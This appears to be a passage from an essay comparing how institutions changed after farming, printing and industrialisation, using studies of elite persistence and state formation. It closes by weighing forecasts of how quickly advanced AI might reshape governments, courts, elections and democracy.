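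His point also matters for judging how much abolition changed. Kopsidis and Bromley say that German guilds had largely lost control of industrial production by 1800, except in traditional craft shops. A law abolishing such a guild provides a clear end date for an institution that had been declining for generations.

### Whether the same families stayed on top

The abolition of slavery and serfdom usually favoured masters over the people they had controlled. Britain paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the slaves. Many Prussian peasants gave up a third or a half of their land to their lords in exchange for full ownership of the rest. So a labour system could end without ruining the families that had profited from it.

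British landowners did well during the first century of industrialisation. A government survey in the early 1870s showed that fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. This fits Mayer's view that old elites were still dominant late in the nineteenth century.

David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the aristocracy's fall from about 1880. Railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain, which lowered farm rents. Irish tenants bought out their landlords with government loans, and from 1894 heavier death duties made estates harder to pass on. Landowners also lost their hold on the Commons as the electorate grew, and many sold land after the First World War. A famous estimate held that a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, though later research suggests much less. Industrial transport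 clearly contributed to the decline, but more than a century after Arkwright opened his mill. In *Who Owns England?* (2019), Guy Shrubsole estimated that the aristocracy and gentry still owned around 30% of England.

American slaveholders suffered a far more sudden loss when emancipation wiped out their largest asset without compensation. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson followed slaveholding families through the census in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021). In 1870, households that had owned more slaves were much poorer than other southern households that had been equally rich before the war. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, possibly with help from marriages and connections to other elite families.

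### Surnames and grandchildren

The economic historian Gregory Clark makes a much broader claim in *The Son Also Rises* (2014). *Long-term social mobility is low* (Collins 2012) describes the method Clark used with Neil Cummins. They took rare surnames, which identify something like a large extended family, and compared their share of high-status jobs with their share of the population. If one person in 10,000 has a surname but ten in 10,000 doctors do, the family is overrepresented tenfold among doctors. Repeating the count for each generation shows how fast the advantage fades.

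The underlying model is simple:

next generation's status = *b* × this generation's status + luck

Here, *b* is the share of a family's status, measured as distance from the average, that parents pass on to their children. Studies that compare the incomes of parents and children often find a *b* of 0.2 to 0.5, while Clark finds 0.7 to 0.8. With a *b* of 0.4, about 6% of an advantage remains after three generations. With 0.75, 42% remains after three generations, and it takes ten to fall to about 6%. Clark's most striking conclusion, as summarised by the think tank Brookings, is that mobility is no higher now than in the Middle Ages. If so, industrialisation changed the occupations of elite families without changing how long they kept their status.

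Many researchers dispute Clark's number. Torche and Corvalan (2018), in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data*, argue that surname averages can't be compared with figures for individuals. People who share a surname may also share an ethnic group or home region, and differences between these groups can last even when individuals within them rise and fall quickly. Clark replies that ordinary studies underestimate *b* because they rely on one noisy measure of a family's true standing, such as earnings. Vosters (2018), in *Is the Simple Law of Mobility Really a Law?*, tested this by combining several measures for American families, and the estimate hardly rose. Solon (2018) reviewed the research on mobility over several generations. In an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How universal are rates of social mobility across time and societies?* (2015), he rejects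 a universal law in which *b* is always 0.7 or more.

Researchers also disagree about what families pass on. Clark calls it "underlying social competence", but his figures cannot separate talent from useful connections, and Reeves and Venator (2014) object in *Social Mobility and The Son Also Rises* that it might just as well be social status.

Whether *b* changed matters more than its exact value for judging the effect of industrialisation. Surname averages are a reasonable way to follow an old elite as a group, even if they are a poor guide to a typical child's chances. Comparisons over centuries are harder to trust because the records used to measure status differ by period, from medieval university rolls to modern lists of doctors, and because ambitious people sometimes adopted grander names.

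China is a harsher test of whether elites persist, because its government tried to destroy the old elite. Communist officials took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 they kept many of these families' children out of higher education. Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror, David Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, found that these policies largely removed the elite's advantage in the next generation. But the old elite's grandchildren now earn about 16% more than others and have about 11% more years of schooling. The economists suggest that parents passed on skills and attitudes to work, and that family networks survived.

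An advantage of 16% is far smaller than the gap between a landlord and a landless labourer in 1940. The survey also misses families who fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong and people who left no descendants because officials or mobs killed them. These results show that an advantage returned, not that the elite kept its position throughout.

### Why studies of long persistence can mislead

Other researchers look for persistence in places instead of families, testing whether an old boundary or event predicts conditions today. In a 2010 study, the economist Melissa Dell examined the *mita*, under which Spain's colonial government made districts in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in mines. Spain abolished it in 1812. Dell compared places just inside the old boundary in Peru with places just outside it, and found that household consumption was about a quarter lower inside almost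 two centuries later. If such results are right, a labour institution can affect people long after it is abolished.

Morgan Kelly, who also questioned the link between Catholic devotion and slow industrialisation in France, thinks many of these results are unreliable. Neighbouring places resemble one another in climate, soil, income and much else, so a hundred towns in one region may provide little more information than a handful. Standard tests treat each town as independent evidence, so they greatly overstate how certain the results are.

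*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) uses simulated data to show that a standard test can find links between past and present where none exist. In the simulations, each of 250 towns had a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Neighbouring towns had similar values, but the historical values were unrelated to the modern ones. The test found a statistically significant link in 38% of cases, when it should have done so in about 5%.

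Conley and Kelly then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published studies, with controls for broad geographical trends and a stricter test. Only two remained significant at the 5% level. Kelly had earlier found in *Understanding Persistence*, which covered 25 studies, that simple geographical controls typically cut the size of the effect by more than half. Conley and Kelly stress that this does not disprove any of the studies. History may matter as much as its advocates believe, but the available data usually can't show it.

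The French occupation study has a similar weakness, because most of the occupied territories were close together in western and northern Germany. The criticism applies less directly to studies that follow families, such as those of slaveholders' sons and Chinese grandchildren.

The rules about labour therefore changed most and family advantage probably least, though historians can date a law far more securely than they can measure a family's standing over two centuries. Legislators and conquerors could abolish a lord's right to forced labour on a particular day, but they found it much harder to take away his children's knowledge and connections.

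## Farming and printing as comparison cases

The Industrial Revolution may have been unusual, so it is a weak basis for a forecast on its own. Farming took thousands of years to change how most people lived, while printing reached 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities within fifty years. If institutions had responded at a similar pace to all three, we would have more reason to base a forecast on the industrial record.

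### From crops to states

People in the Fertile Crescent, which runs from the eastern Mediterranean to Iraq, were growing cereals by about 9000 BCE. The first known state arose in southern Iraq around 3500 BCE. The gap between early farming and the first state is roughly as long as the time from that state to today.

*Transition to agriculture and first state presence* (Borcan, Olsson and Putterman, 2021) measures the time between the transition to agriculture and the first state in the territories of 159 present-day countries. It dates the transition to when a substantial population relied mainly on crops and livestock, often long after people grew the first crops. In the eight countries whose first states had no earlier state to copy, such as Egypt and Mexico, the average lag was 3,406 years. It was 3,100 years where states developed from within and 2,731 years where outsiders imposed them.

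The lag between the start of farming and the first state was shorter in places that took up farming later. It was about 5,000 years in Turkey but only 600 in Angola. A region that began farming 1,000 years earlier than another typically had a state only 300 to 400 years earlier. Later farmers could copy a neighbouring state, or a neighbouring state could conquer them. Borcan and colleagues found no link between the two dates among countries that got their first state after 1450, mostly from European colonisers.

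States also spread slowly. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022), drawing on the political scientist James Scott, suggests that most people came under centralised government only in the seventeenth century.

### Surplus or taxable grain

The usual explanation of why farming led to states, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that farmers grew more food than they needed and the surplus fed rulers, soldiers and officials. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, object that population normally grows to consume any extra food, leaving no surplus. Foragers also became more productive over time, yet they stayed in small and fairly equal groups.

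"The Origin of the State: Land Productivity or Appropriability?" argues that states arose where rulers could take the crop. Wheat ripens all at once and farmers must store it for the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry it away. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. Taxing grain could even create a surplus. If a ruler takes grain from farmers who have none to spare, their numbers fall, and each remaining farmer has more land and grows more than one family needs.

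Mayshar and colleagues tested this with several datasets, including an atlas of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies. The atlas ranks political hierarchy in five steps, from no authority above the village to a large state. Societies that lived mainly on cereals ranked about 0.7 steps higher than others. Since rulers might have made their subjects grow cereals, the economists also used climate to predict where cereals would yield more calories than roots, and found an effect of slightly more than one step. After they controlled for cereal farming, land productivity had no clear effect on hierarchy.

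They also used the exchange of crops across the Atlantic after 1492, when maize, potatoes and cassava reached the Old World and wheat and rice reached the New. Hierarchy tended to grow where the exchange gave cereals a bigger advantage over roots, but not where it only made the land more productive.

Most of the societies in the atlas date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, thousands of years after farming began. Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) replicated *The Origin of the State* and reproduced its main figures, but found weaker support for the atlas result when they made other reasonable choices in the analysis. When they capped the top 3% of values for the cereal advantage, the estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. Among societies that farmed, those that relied more on farming had more hierarchy whatever they grew. The replication did not retest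 the archaeological evidence or the Atlantic exchange.

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) used a family tree of languages to infer the order of events in 868 cultures. Grain growing most likely came before states, while intensive farming was as likely to result from states as to cause them. They warn that these findings depend on their model's assumptions and, in some cases, on small samples.

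Another explanation is geography. *The Origins of States* describes research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who found that states tended to form where poor land surrounded fertile land, as in the Nile valley. Farmers there could not easily move away from a ruler. This is compatible with the grain theory, since a tax collector needs both a crop he can carry and farmers who stay put. If either explanation is right, who can control the output may matter more than how much a technology increases it.

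### What the farming case leaves out

Nobody can trace a named institution from before farming to after it, because writing appeared only around 3300 BCE, after the first states. Archaeologists can find a shrine or a burial ground, but they can't tell whether the same clan or cult kept it going for a thousand years. Without a list of the institutions that foragers had, nobody can count how many survived.

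The lag of about 3,000 years is therefore the time before a new institution appeared. The old ones may have had much less time to adapt. When farmers from the continent reached Britain around 4000 BCE, they left far more descendants than the foragers already living there. Many foraging groups may have lost their way of life within a few generations of meeting farmers, long before Britain had anything like a state.

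### From Gutenberg to Protestant states

Printing left much better records than farming did. Johann Gutenberg built his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and his Bible was on sale by 1455. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) puts the number of books printed by 1500 at about eight million, while *What is an Incunabulum?* puts it at about 20 million. Martin Luther published his complaints against the Catholic Church in 1517 and had sold more than 300,000 copies of his works by 1520. The duchy of Prussia became the first Lutheran state in 1525. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let each prince in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and Calvinist princes gained the same legal standing in 1648.

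The fairest start date elsewhere is the arrival of the press in each country.

| Country | First press | Break with Rome | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1483 | 1527 | 44 |
| Scotland | 1508 | 1560 | 52 |
| Denmark | 1482 | 1536 | 54 |
| England | 1476 | 1534 | 58 |

None of these was quick enough to count as an abrupt break. The lags are similar partly because the Reformation reached all four countries in the same few decades, so the lags aren't four independent measurements of how long printing takes to affect a church.

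### Whether the press made cities Protestant

Rubin found that European cities with a press by 1500 were 9 percentage points more likely than other cities to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600, after allowing for size, bishops, universities, location and other differences. He found no clear difference in 1530. In the raw figures, cities with a press were less likely to become Protestant, but printers preferred large cities and the Church was one of their best customers, so many presses were in places where Catholicism was strong.

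Printers may have chosen cities that were already open to reform, for example because more people there could read. To address this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's associates kept the recipe for their metal type secret, so printing spread outwards as they and their apprentices moved. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, for reasons that should have had nothing to do with religion. Rubin also controlled for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli worked.

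This method gave a far larger effect of 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. In the published version, Rubin (2014) describes the 1600 figure as a minimum.

The claim that the press had some effect is more credible than the exact numbers. Rubin found no clear effect for 1530 with one method and a 52-point effect with another. The larger estimate depends heavily on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. A different statistical model gave weaker results, and the effect in 1600 disappeared. His comparison also leaves out countries where every city ended up with the same religion, including Italy, where Venice stayed Catholic despite being one of Europe's largest printing centres. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the book*, accept that print was crucial in Germany but question whether the German pattern applies elsewhere.

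The Reformation also affected printing. Pettegree, in *Print and the Reformation*, describes how it revolutionised the book market, and Binzel, Link and Ramachandran conclude that it was decisive in promoting printing in everyday languages. Rubin excludes this effect by counting only presses that existed by 1500, before the Reformation began, but the Reformation probably caused much of the later growth in printing.

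Two other cases suggest a weaker link between printing and religious revolt. A church council had the Bohemian priest Jan Hus burned for heresy in 1415. His followers won formal concessions from the Catholic Church in 1436, before Gutenberg had a working press. In China, printers were producing whole books by the ninth century, and the government later had the Confucian classics printed. Cheaper books helped more candidates study for the civil service examinations, so printing there probably strengthened the official doctrine.

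### The Long Reformation

During the Reformation, laws changed much faster than beliefs. Since the 1990s, historians such as Eamon Duffy have described a "Long Reformation" that took several generations and, on some accounts, continued into the eighteenth century. They argue that Catholicism was still popular in England when Henry VIII broke with Rome, and that many people became Protestant slowly and unevenly.

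Duffy's best-known example is Morebath, a small parish in Devon where Christopher Trychay was priest from 1520 to 1574. England left the Catholic Church, returned to it and left again while he was there. When the government ordered parishes to get rid of their Catholic vestments, his parishioners kept some at home and brought them back after Catholicism returned. By the end of his life they were worshipping from an English prayer book.

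The English Reformation could be slow for a village congregation but abrupt for an organisation with property. Henry VIII's government closed every monastery in the country between 1536 and 1540, about sixty years after England's first press opened, without giving the monks the time to adjust that congregations had.

The papacy survived too. The pope lost his authority over England, Scandinavia and much of Germany, but the Council of Trent (1545–63) reformed the training of priests and restated Catholic doctrine. Rubin notes that many Austrian cities had turned Protestant by 1560 but became Catholic again later in the century. The Holy Roman Empire, which had to accommodate two hostile faiths from 1555, lasted until 1806.

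### The three transitions compared

The dates for industry below come from Britain, counted from the Cromford mill of 1771.

| | Farming | Printing | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to the first major break | About 5,000, to the first state | 75, to the first Lutheran state | 53–61, to the repeal of the union ban and the first Reform Act |
| Years to a typical break | About 3,000 | About 50, in four northern kingdoms | About 75, for four major laws |
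| What survived | Unknown | The papacy, the Holy Roman Empire, most monarchies and universities | The four largest religions, Parliament, 11 of 19 large European states (to 1914) |
| Evidence that the technology was the cause | Good that farming came first, disputed on why states followed | Fair for German cities, weak elsewhere | Good for some colonial conquests, mixed for the vote, weak for the end of serfdom |

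The rows compare events as different as a state forming among farmers, a king leaving the Catholic Church and a parliament passing a factory law. Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for comparing them, because economies grew so slowly in the farming era.

Even so, the Industrial Revolution looks fairly ordinary compared with printing. Each began to change major institutions after fifty to eighty years and left many of the best-known ones in place.

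Later adopters also tended to change sooner after the technology reached them. This is clearest for farming, but it also happened with printing. Sweden broke with Rome 44 years after its first press, compared with 75 years from Gutenberg to the first Lutheran state. With industrialisation, most German states lost their independence within about 30 years of mechanised production reaching Germany. Latecomers could change faster because they copied what pioneers had worked out slowly, or because they lost a war to them. The delay in the first country may therefore be a poor guide to how much time others will have. Some changes still came slowly to latecomers, however. Germany's parliament did not gain control of the government until more than seventy years after mechanised production arrived.

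### Why three cases can't give a probability

It is tempting to say that all three technologies eventually remade major institutions, so the next large one probably will too. Three cases would be weak evidence even if someone had picked them at random. Suppose only half of all major technologies have this effect. The chance that three random ones all do is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or one in eight, which is hardly rare. The three cases are not independent either. Industrial societies depended on farming to feed their towns and on print to spread technical knowledge.

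The bigger problem is that farming, printing and industry are not a random sample of new technologies. Historians study them as revolutions because so much changed afterwards, so judging the effect of new technology from these three would overstate it.

The three cases also leave out technologies that people expected to have large effects but that had smaller ones. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, and people still pay for it. To estimate how often a promising technology remakes institutions, a researcher would need a list of technologies that people at the time expected to transform society, including those that did not.

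## Whether institutions respond to years or to the amount of change

The record of the industrial era covers about 150 years, and AI might bring as much change in far less time. If AI packs a century of change into a decade, a forecaster with even a complete record would still have to decide whether an institution faces ten years of risk or a hundred. The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts.

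### Two ways of counting the risk

As an illustration, suppose that 80% of institutions survived 150 years of industrialisation. With a constant hazard rate *h*,

(1 − *h*)^150 = 0.8

so *h* is about 0.15% a year. If risk depends on how many years pass, the share that survives *t* years is

0.8^(*t*/150)

which comes to 98.5% over ten years. If risk depends on how much changes, the share is

0.8^*m*

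where *m* is the amount of change compared with industrialisation. If AI brings the same amount in ten years, 80% survive. If it brings twice as much, 64% do.

The table adds two cases with real starting figures: the larger European states from 1760 to 1914, and written constitutions. It assumes a constant risk for both.

| Starting figure | Ten years, counted by years | The industrial era's change in ten years | Twice that change |
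|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 80% survive 150 years | 98.5% | 80% | 64% |
| Large states: 58% survived 154 years | 96.5% | 58% | 34% |
| Constitutions: half last 19 years | 69% | 0.4% | Almost none |

Whether a forecaster counts by years or by the amount of change matters most for short-lived institutions. A forecaster who counts by years expects most of today's constitutions to still be in force in a decade, while one who counts by change expects nearly all of them to be gone.

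Institutions could respond to both years and the amount of change. Venice and Poland–Lithuania fell for reasons that had little to do with machines, so part of the industrial era's risk came from the passing of time. If time accounted for half the risk in the invented example, and AI brought as much change in ten years as industrialisation did over its whole course, about 89% of institutions would survive.

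These formulas give only averages. If 100 institutions each have an independent 80% chance of surviving, between 72 and 88 will probably survive. If instead the only danger is one war with a 20% chance of destroying them all, the average is still 80, but either all 100 survive or none do. History has been somewhere between these two cases. Governments suppressed over 50 European universities in eighteen years, and the First World War brought down four dynasties.

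The formulas also leave out the effect of speed. When risk depends only on the amount of change, 80% survive whether the change takes ten years or a hundred. But people who worry about fast change usually think institutions need time to notice a problem, argue about it and try out remedies. If squeezing the same change into ten years doubled the risk from each part of it, survival would fall from 80% to 64%.

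"Amount of change" also has no natural unit. It is hard to add together a doubling of the world economy, a new weapon and the loss of a common occupation.

### Countries that industrialised quickly

Late industrialisers provide a rough test, because they went through similar changes much faster than Britain. By the usual estimates, South Korea's income per head rose about sevenfold between 1960 and 1990, an increase that had taken Britain roughly two centuries. South Korea's state and main religions survived those thirty years, but the country had two military takeovers and adopted or thoroughly rewrote its constitution five times, most recently in 1987.

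South Korea's constitutions seem to fit the idea that institutions respond to the amount of change, while its state fits the idea that they respond to years. But the country was founded only in 1948, and young constitutions tend to be short-lived whether or not a country is industrialising. The United States also protected it against its most dangerous neighbour. The comparison with AI looks optimistic because South Korean officials could study countries that had already industrialised, but no country has been through a transition to advanced AI.

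### A century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think such compression is likely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they ask the reader to imagine all the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the first ten years. People would first walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Second World War would last about seven months. Some 30 newly independent states would write their constitutions within a year, and the Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours.

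If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. The danger, in their account, is that technology would speed up while people would not. They compare it to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

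Their reason for expecting this is that AI could do research. They model technological progress as

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. The power of 0.75 allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and dividing by *A*^2.4 allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which gives steady technological growth of 1.25%. To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort must first jump by a factor of 21.5, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or about 29-fold over the decade. The total increase is roughly 620-fold.

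In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, far more than this requires. But some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers there are. An alternative formula that allows for this still gives slightly more than tenfold progress, but only if ideas don't get harder to find, and they accept that the case is then no longer clear.

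They also point out that average progress could be very fast even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. This supports their argument about technology but weakens any inference about institutions, because a century's worth of progress in mathematics would not strain a parliament nearly as much as the century that brought railways, trade unions and mass suffrage.

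### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson made a much more extreme forecast from the history of economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred model, the economy had passed through three modes of growth, each over a hundred times faster than the last.

| Mode | Time for the economy to double |
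|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

If a fourth growth mode sped up by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. By rough estimates, world output doubled two or three times in the 150 years after 1760. Measured in doublings, institutions would therefore go through as much change as in the whole of industrialisation every three to seven weeks. This may be a stronger reason to doubt that doublings are the right unit than to expect most institutions to collapse.

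The forecast depends heavily on the model. Hanson also tried a version that adds up four growth curves, and it allowed a new doubling time from about three weeks to four years. The dates are even less certain. His preferred model gave 1976 and 1996 as possible dates for the next transition, and both had passed when he wrote. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

He tested the models by fitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth.

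Growth since 2000 has not supported that model either. The economy was then doubling about every 15 years, and under the model the doubling time should have been falling towards 6.3 years. World output has instead grown by 3–4% a year, a rate at which it doubles in around twenty years.

The data are a deeper problem, because the early points among Hanson's 54 combine guesses about population with an assumption about income. A flexible curve with a generous allowance for error will fit almost any such series. In 1960 three researchers fitted world population with a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Even if Hanson's three modes are real, they provide only two jumps between economies for predicting a third, plus one from the growth of animal brains. Hanson seems to have become more cautious. In May 2000 he wrote that it was hard to avoid concluding that a dramatic change would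 come within a century, but by December he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" one.

*A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped to a new mode. The difference matters for forecasts because, according to AI Impacts, separate modes would mean slower growth than continuous acceleration for as long as the present mode lasts, and then perhaps a sudden jump.

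Theoretical models of explosive growth can be just as sensitive. In some, AI replaces all human labour, so output depends only on capital, which people and machines can keep accumulating. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that if the return to extra capital diminishes even slightly, growth eventually settles down. That could take longer than a decade, so the objection bears more on whether explosive growth could last than on whether it could start.

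### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy and society over decades, even if the technology itself improves quickly. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

Their argument is about the steps between a new capability and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) lists four:

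- Researchers develop a new capability.
- Companies turn it into products that work reliably.
- People learn how to use the products.
- Organisations and governments change their structures, procedures and laws.

Each step has its own speed limit, which better AI does not necessarily remove. The last step is the hardest to predict because it requires many people to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm done by the delay in replacing it.

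They also warn against confusing access with use. OpenAI could offer its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to hundreds of millions of people at once, but nearly a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically, which shows that a barrier to use can fall quickly. Courts and tax offices would probably be harder to change than a menu in an app.

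Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position as AI has improved. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said the main effects would take "decades, not months or years". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he and Kapoor again attributed slow effects on jobs to the need for products, new workflows and regulatory approval.

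They acknowledge in their guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly without much human help. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind. Their forecast therefore depends on whether this discontinuity happens, and believers in fast change expect that it will.

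### Cowen's forecast of rebuilding

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects a very large but fairly slow change, in which people have to rebuild essentially all human institutions. He compares this to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank.

His examples include think tanks, where one person with AI agents might do the work of a whole staff, and universities, which he expects to lose status. He imagines that about two-thirds of the well-paid professionals who run much of London could lose their position within 20 to 25 years. Believers may take their questions about scripture to AI instead of a priest, and a small minority may write sacred books of their own. Most of these institutions could keep their names even as they change in these ways.

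Cowen rejects the idea that all this could happen in a year or two, because people have to carry it out. He points out that Americans took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He expects AI to take less time, but he doesn't say how much less, and one precedent isn't enough to estimate it.

If risk depends entirely on the amount of change, Cowen's longer timetable makes no difference. It helps only if institutions use the extra years to adapt.

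### The evidence of 2026

Measured AI capabilities have grown very fast. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction in March cut recent figures by up to 20%, which still leaves more than a fourfold rise in nine months. By May the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

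Firms have moved much more slowly. The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses found that the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to the end of July 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026) both discuss the survey. A PwC survey quoted in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* found that 14% of workers worldwide used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents daily.

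These figures can't be compared directly. A share of firms can't exceed 100%, while the length of a task has no obvious limit. The Census figure counts a firm that drafts emails with AI the same as one that has reorganised around it, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Still, the gap is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it would be hard to explain if greater capability automatically led to greater use.

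Observers writing in 2026 drew opposite conclusions about AI. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, published in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) told economists and officials to expect significant, rapid change. He thinks the world is in the early stages of the "singularity", a period of runaway technological progress. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has unusual access to the evidence and a stake in how people interpret it. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) finds the spread of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

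In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) suggests the AI revolution is less than five years old and could take a century. He thinks comparisons with the Industrial Revolution are right about scale but overlook how few tangible new goods AI has given most people. He also believes society resists change more now than it did in earlier eras.

It is harder to tell whether Narayanan's exception has arrived. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists an August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The essay draws on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), in which AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, and the rapid growth in METR's figures suggests that such results could soon be out of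 date.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a test based on how institutions respond. AI resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and the law adapt to it within years, but not if it overwhelms them within months. He doesn't define "overwhelms", so two people could apply the test to the same court and disagree. But the test does at least focus on institutions, which neither METR nor the Census Bureau measures.

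### Which parts of an institution can speed up

AI could speed up much of what governments do. It can draft a bill, compare it with existing law and summarise thousands of public comments. A tax office could use it to check every return as it arrives instead of auditing a few. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to such tools before they need them.

Reform was rarely slow because of drafting, though. Parliament passed the law giving effect to Edward VIII's abdication in a single day in 1936. The Education Act of 1870 came late largely because of religious rivalry, which faster drafting would not have ended. In the United States, too, speed has depended heavily on agreement. The states ratified the constitutional amendment lowering the voting age to 18 in 100 days in 1971, but an amendment on the pay of members of Congress took from 1789 to 1992.

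Some delays are written into the rules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this requirement may have delayed a Covid vaccine. If technology advanced ten times faster, 15 days would bring as much progress as 150 do now. Legislators can shorten a notice period fairly easily, but the public then has less time to object.

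Elections are much harder to speed up. An American president serves four years, so at ten times the usual pace of technological change, voters would have to judge forty years' worth at one election, as much as occurred from 1925 to 1965. The five British reforms that widened the vote between 1832 and 1928 would all fall within ten years, with perhaps two or three general elections to argue about them. Countries could vote more often, but voters would still need time to learn what had happened and decide what they thought of it. Cowen expects AI to become better than people at debating which institutions are legitimate, but he expects people to insist on holding those debates themselves.

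Courts have a similar difficulty, because a fair hearing takes time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that AI can set off an arms race in legal services, in which each side produces more work without much benefit to society. Faster enforcement could also add to courts' workload. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 tax appeals a year and a quicker tax office generates 5,000. The backlog grows by 4,000 a year unless the government appoints more judges, restricts appeals or lets software decide them. Either of the last two changes would alter what the court does, even though the court would still exist.

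The slowest changes depend on one generation replacing another. Most people who can vote today will still be voting in ten years, with many of the loyalties they have now. If religion declines from one generation to the next, as Stolz and colleagues think, faster computers can do little to speed that up. But Brown's evidence from Britain is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument, because confirmations fell far too quickly in the 1960s for generational replacement to explain the whole decline.

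## Whether AI removes what kept institutions in check

Factory owners needed workers, generals needed soldiers, and finance ministers needed people with wages to tax. When those people went on strike, refused to fight or stopped paying, rulers had to bargain with them or spend heavily on suppressing them. Advanced AI might do the work and the fighting instead. If so, the industrial record could be a poor guide to AI's effects, whether AI spreads quickly or slowly.

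This difference could make institutions weaker or stronger. A ruler could abolish an elected parliament more easily if nobody could strike in protest. But a government without human soldiers can't be brought down by soldiers changing sides, as the Russian monarchy was in 1917.

### Democracy without workers

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argued that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries, provided people are still around. His argument has four premises:

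- States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries.
- Social trends that have lasted only a couple of centuries often reverse.
- Industrialisation gave elites less to fear from democracy and more to fear from refusing it.
- Full automation would undo this.

Garfinkel supported the second premise with examples of trends that did not last. Some Greek city-states were close to democratic for about two hundred years, and European witch-hunting took off in the early sixteenth century but had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. He acknowledged that other trends have lasted, including the spread of Christianity and of states. He estimated a roughly 80% chance, under certain conditions, that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now.

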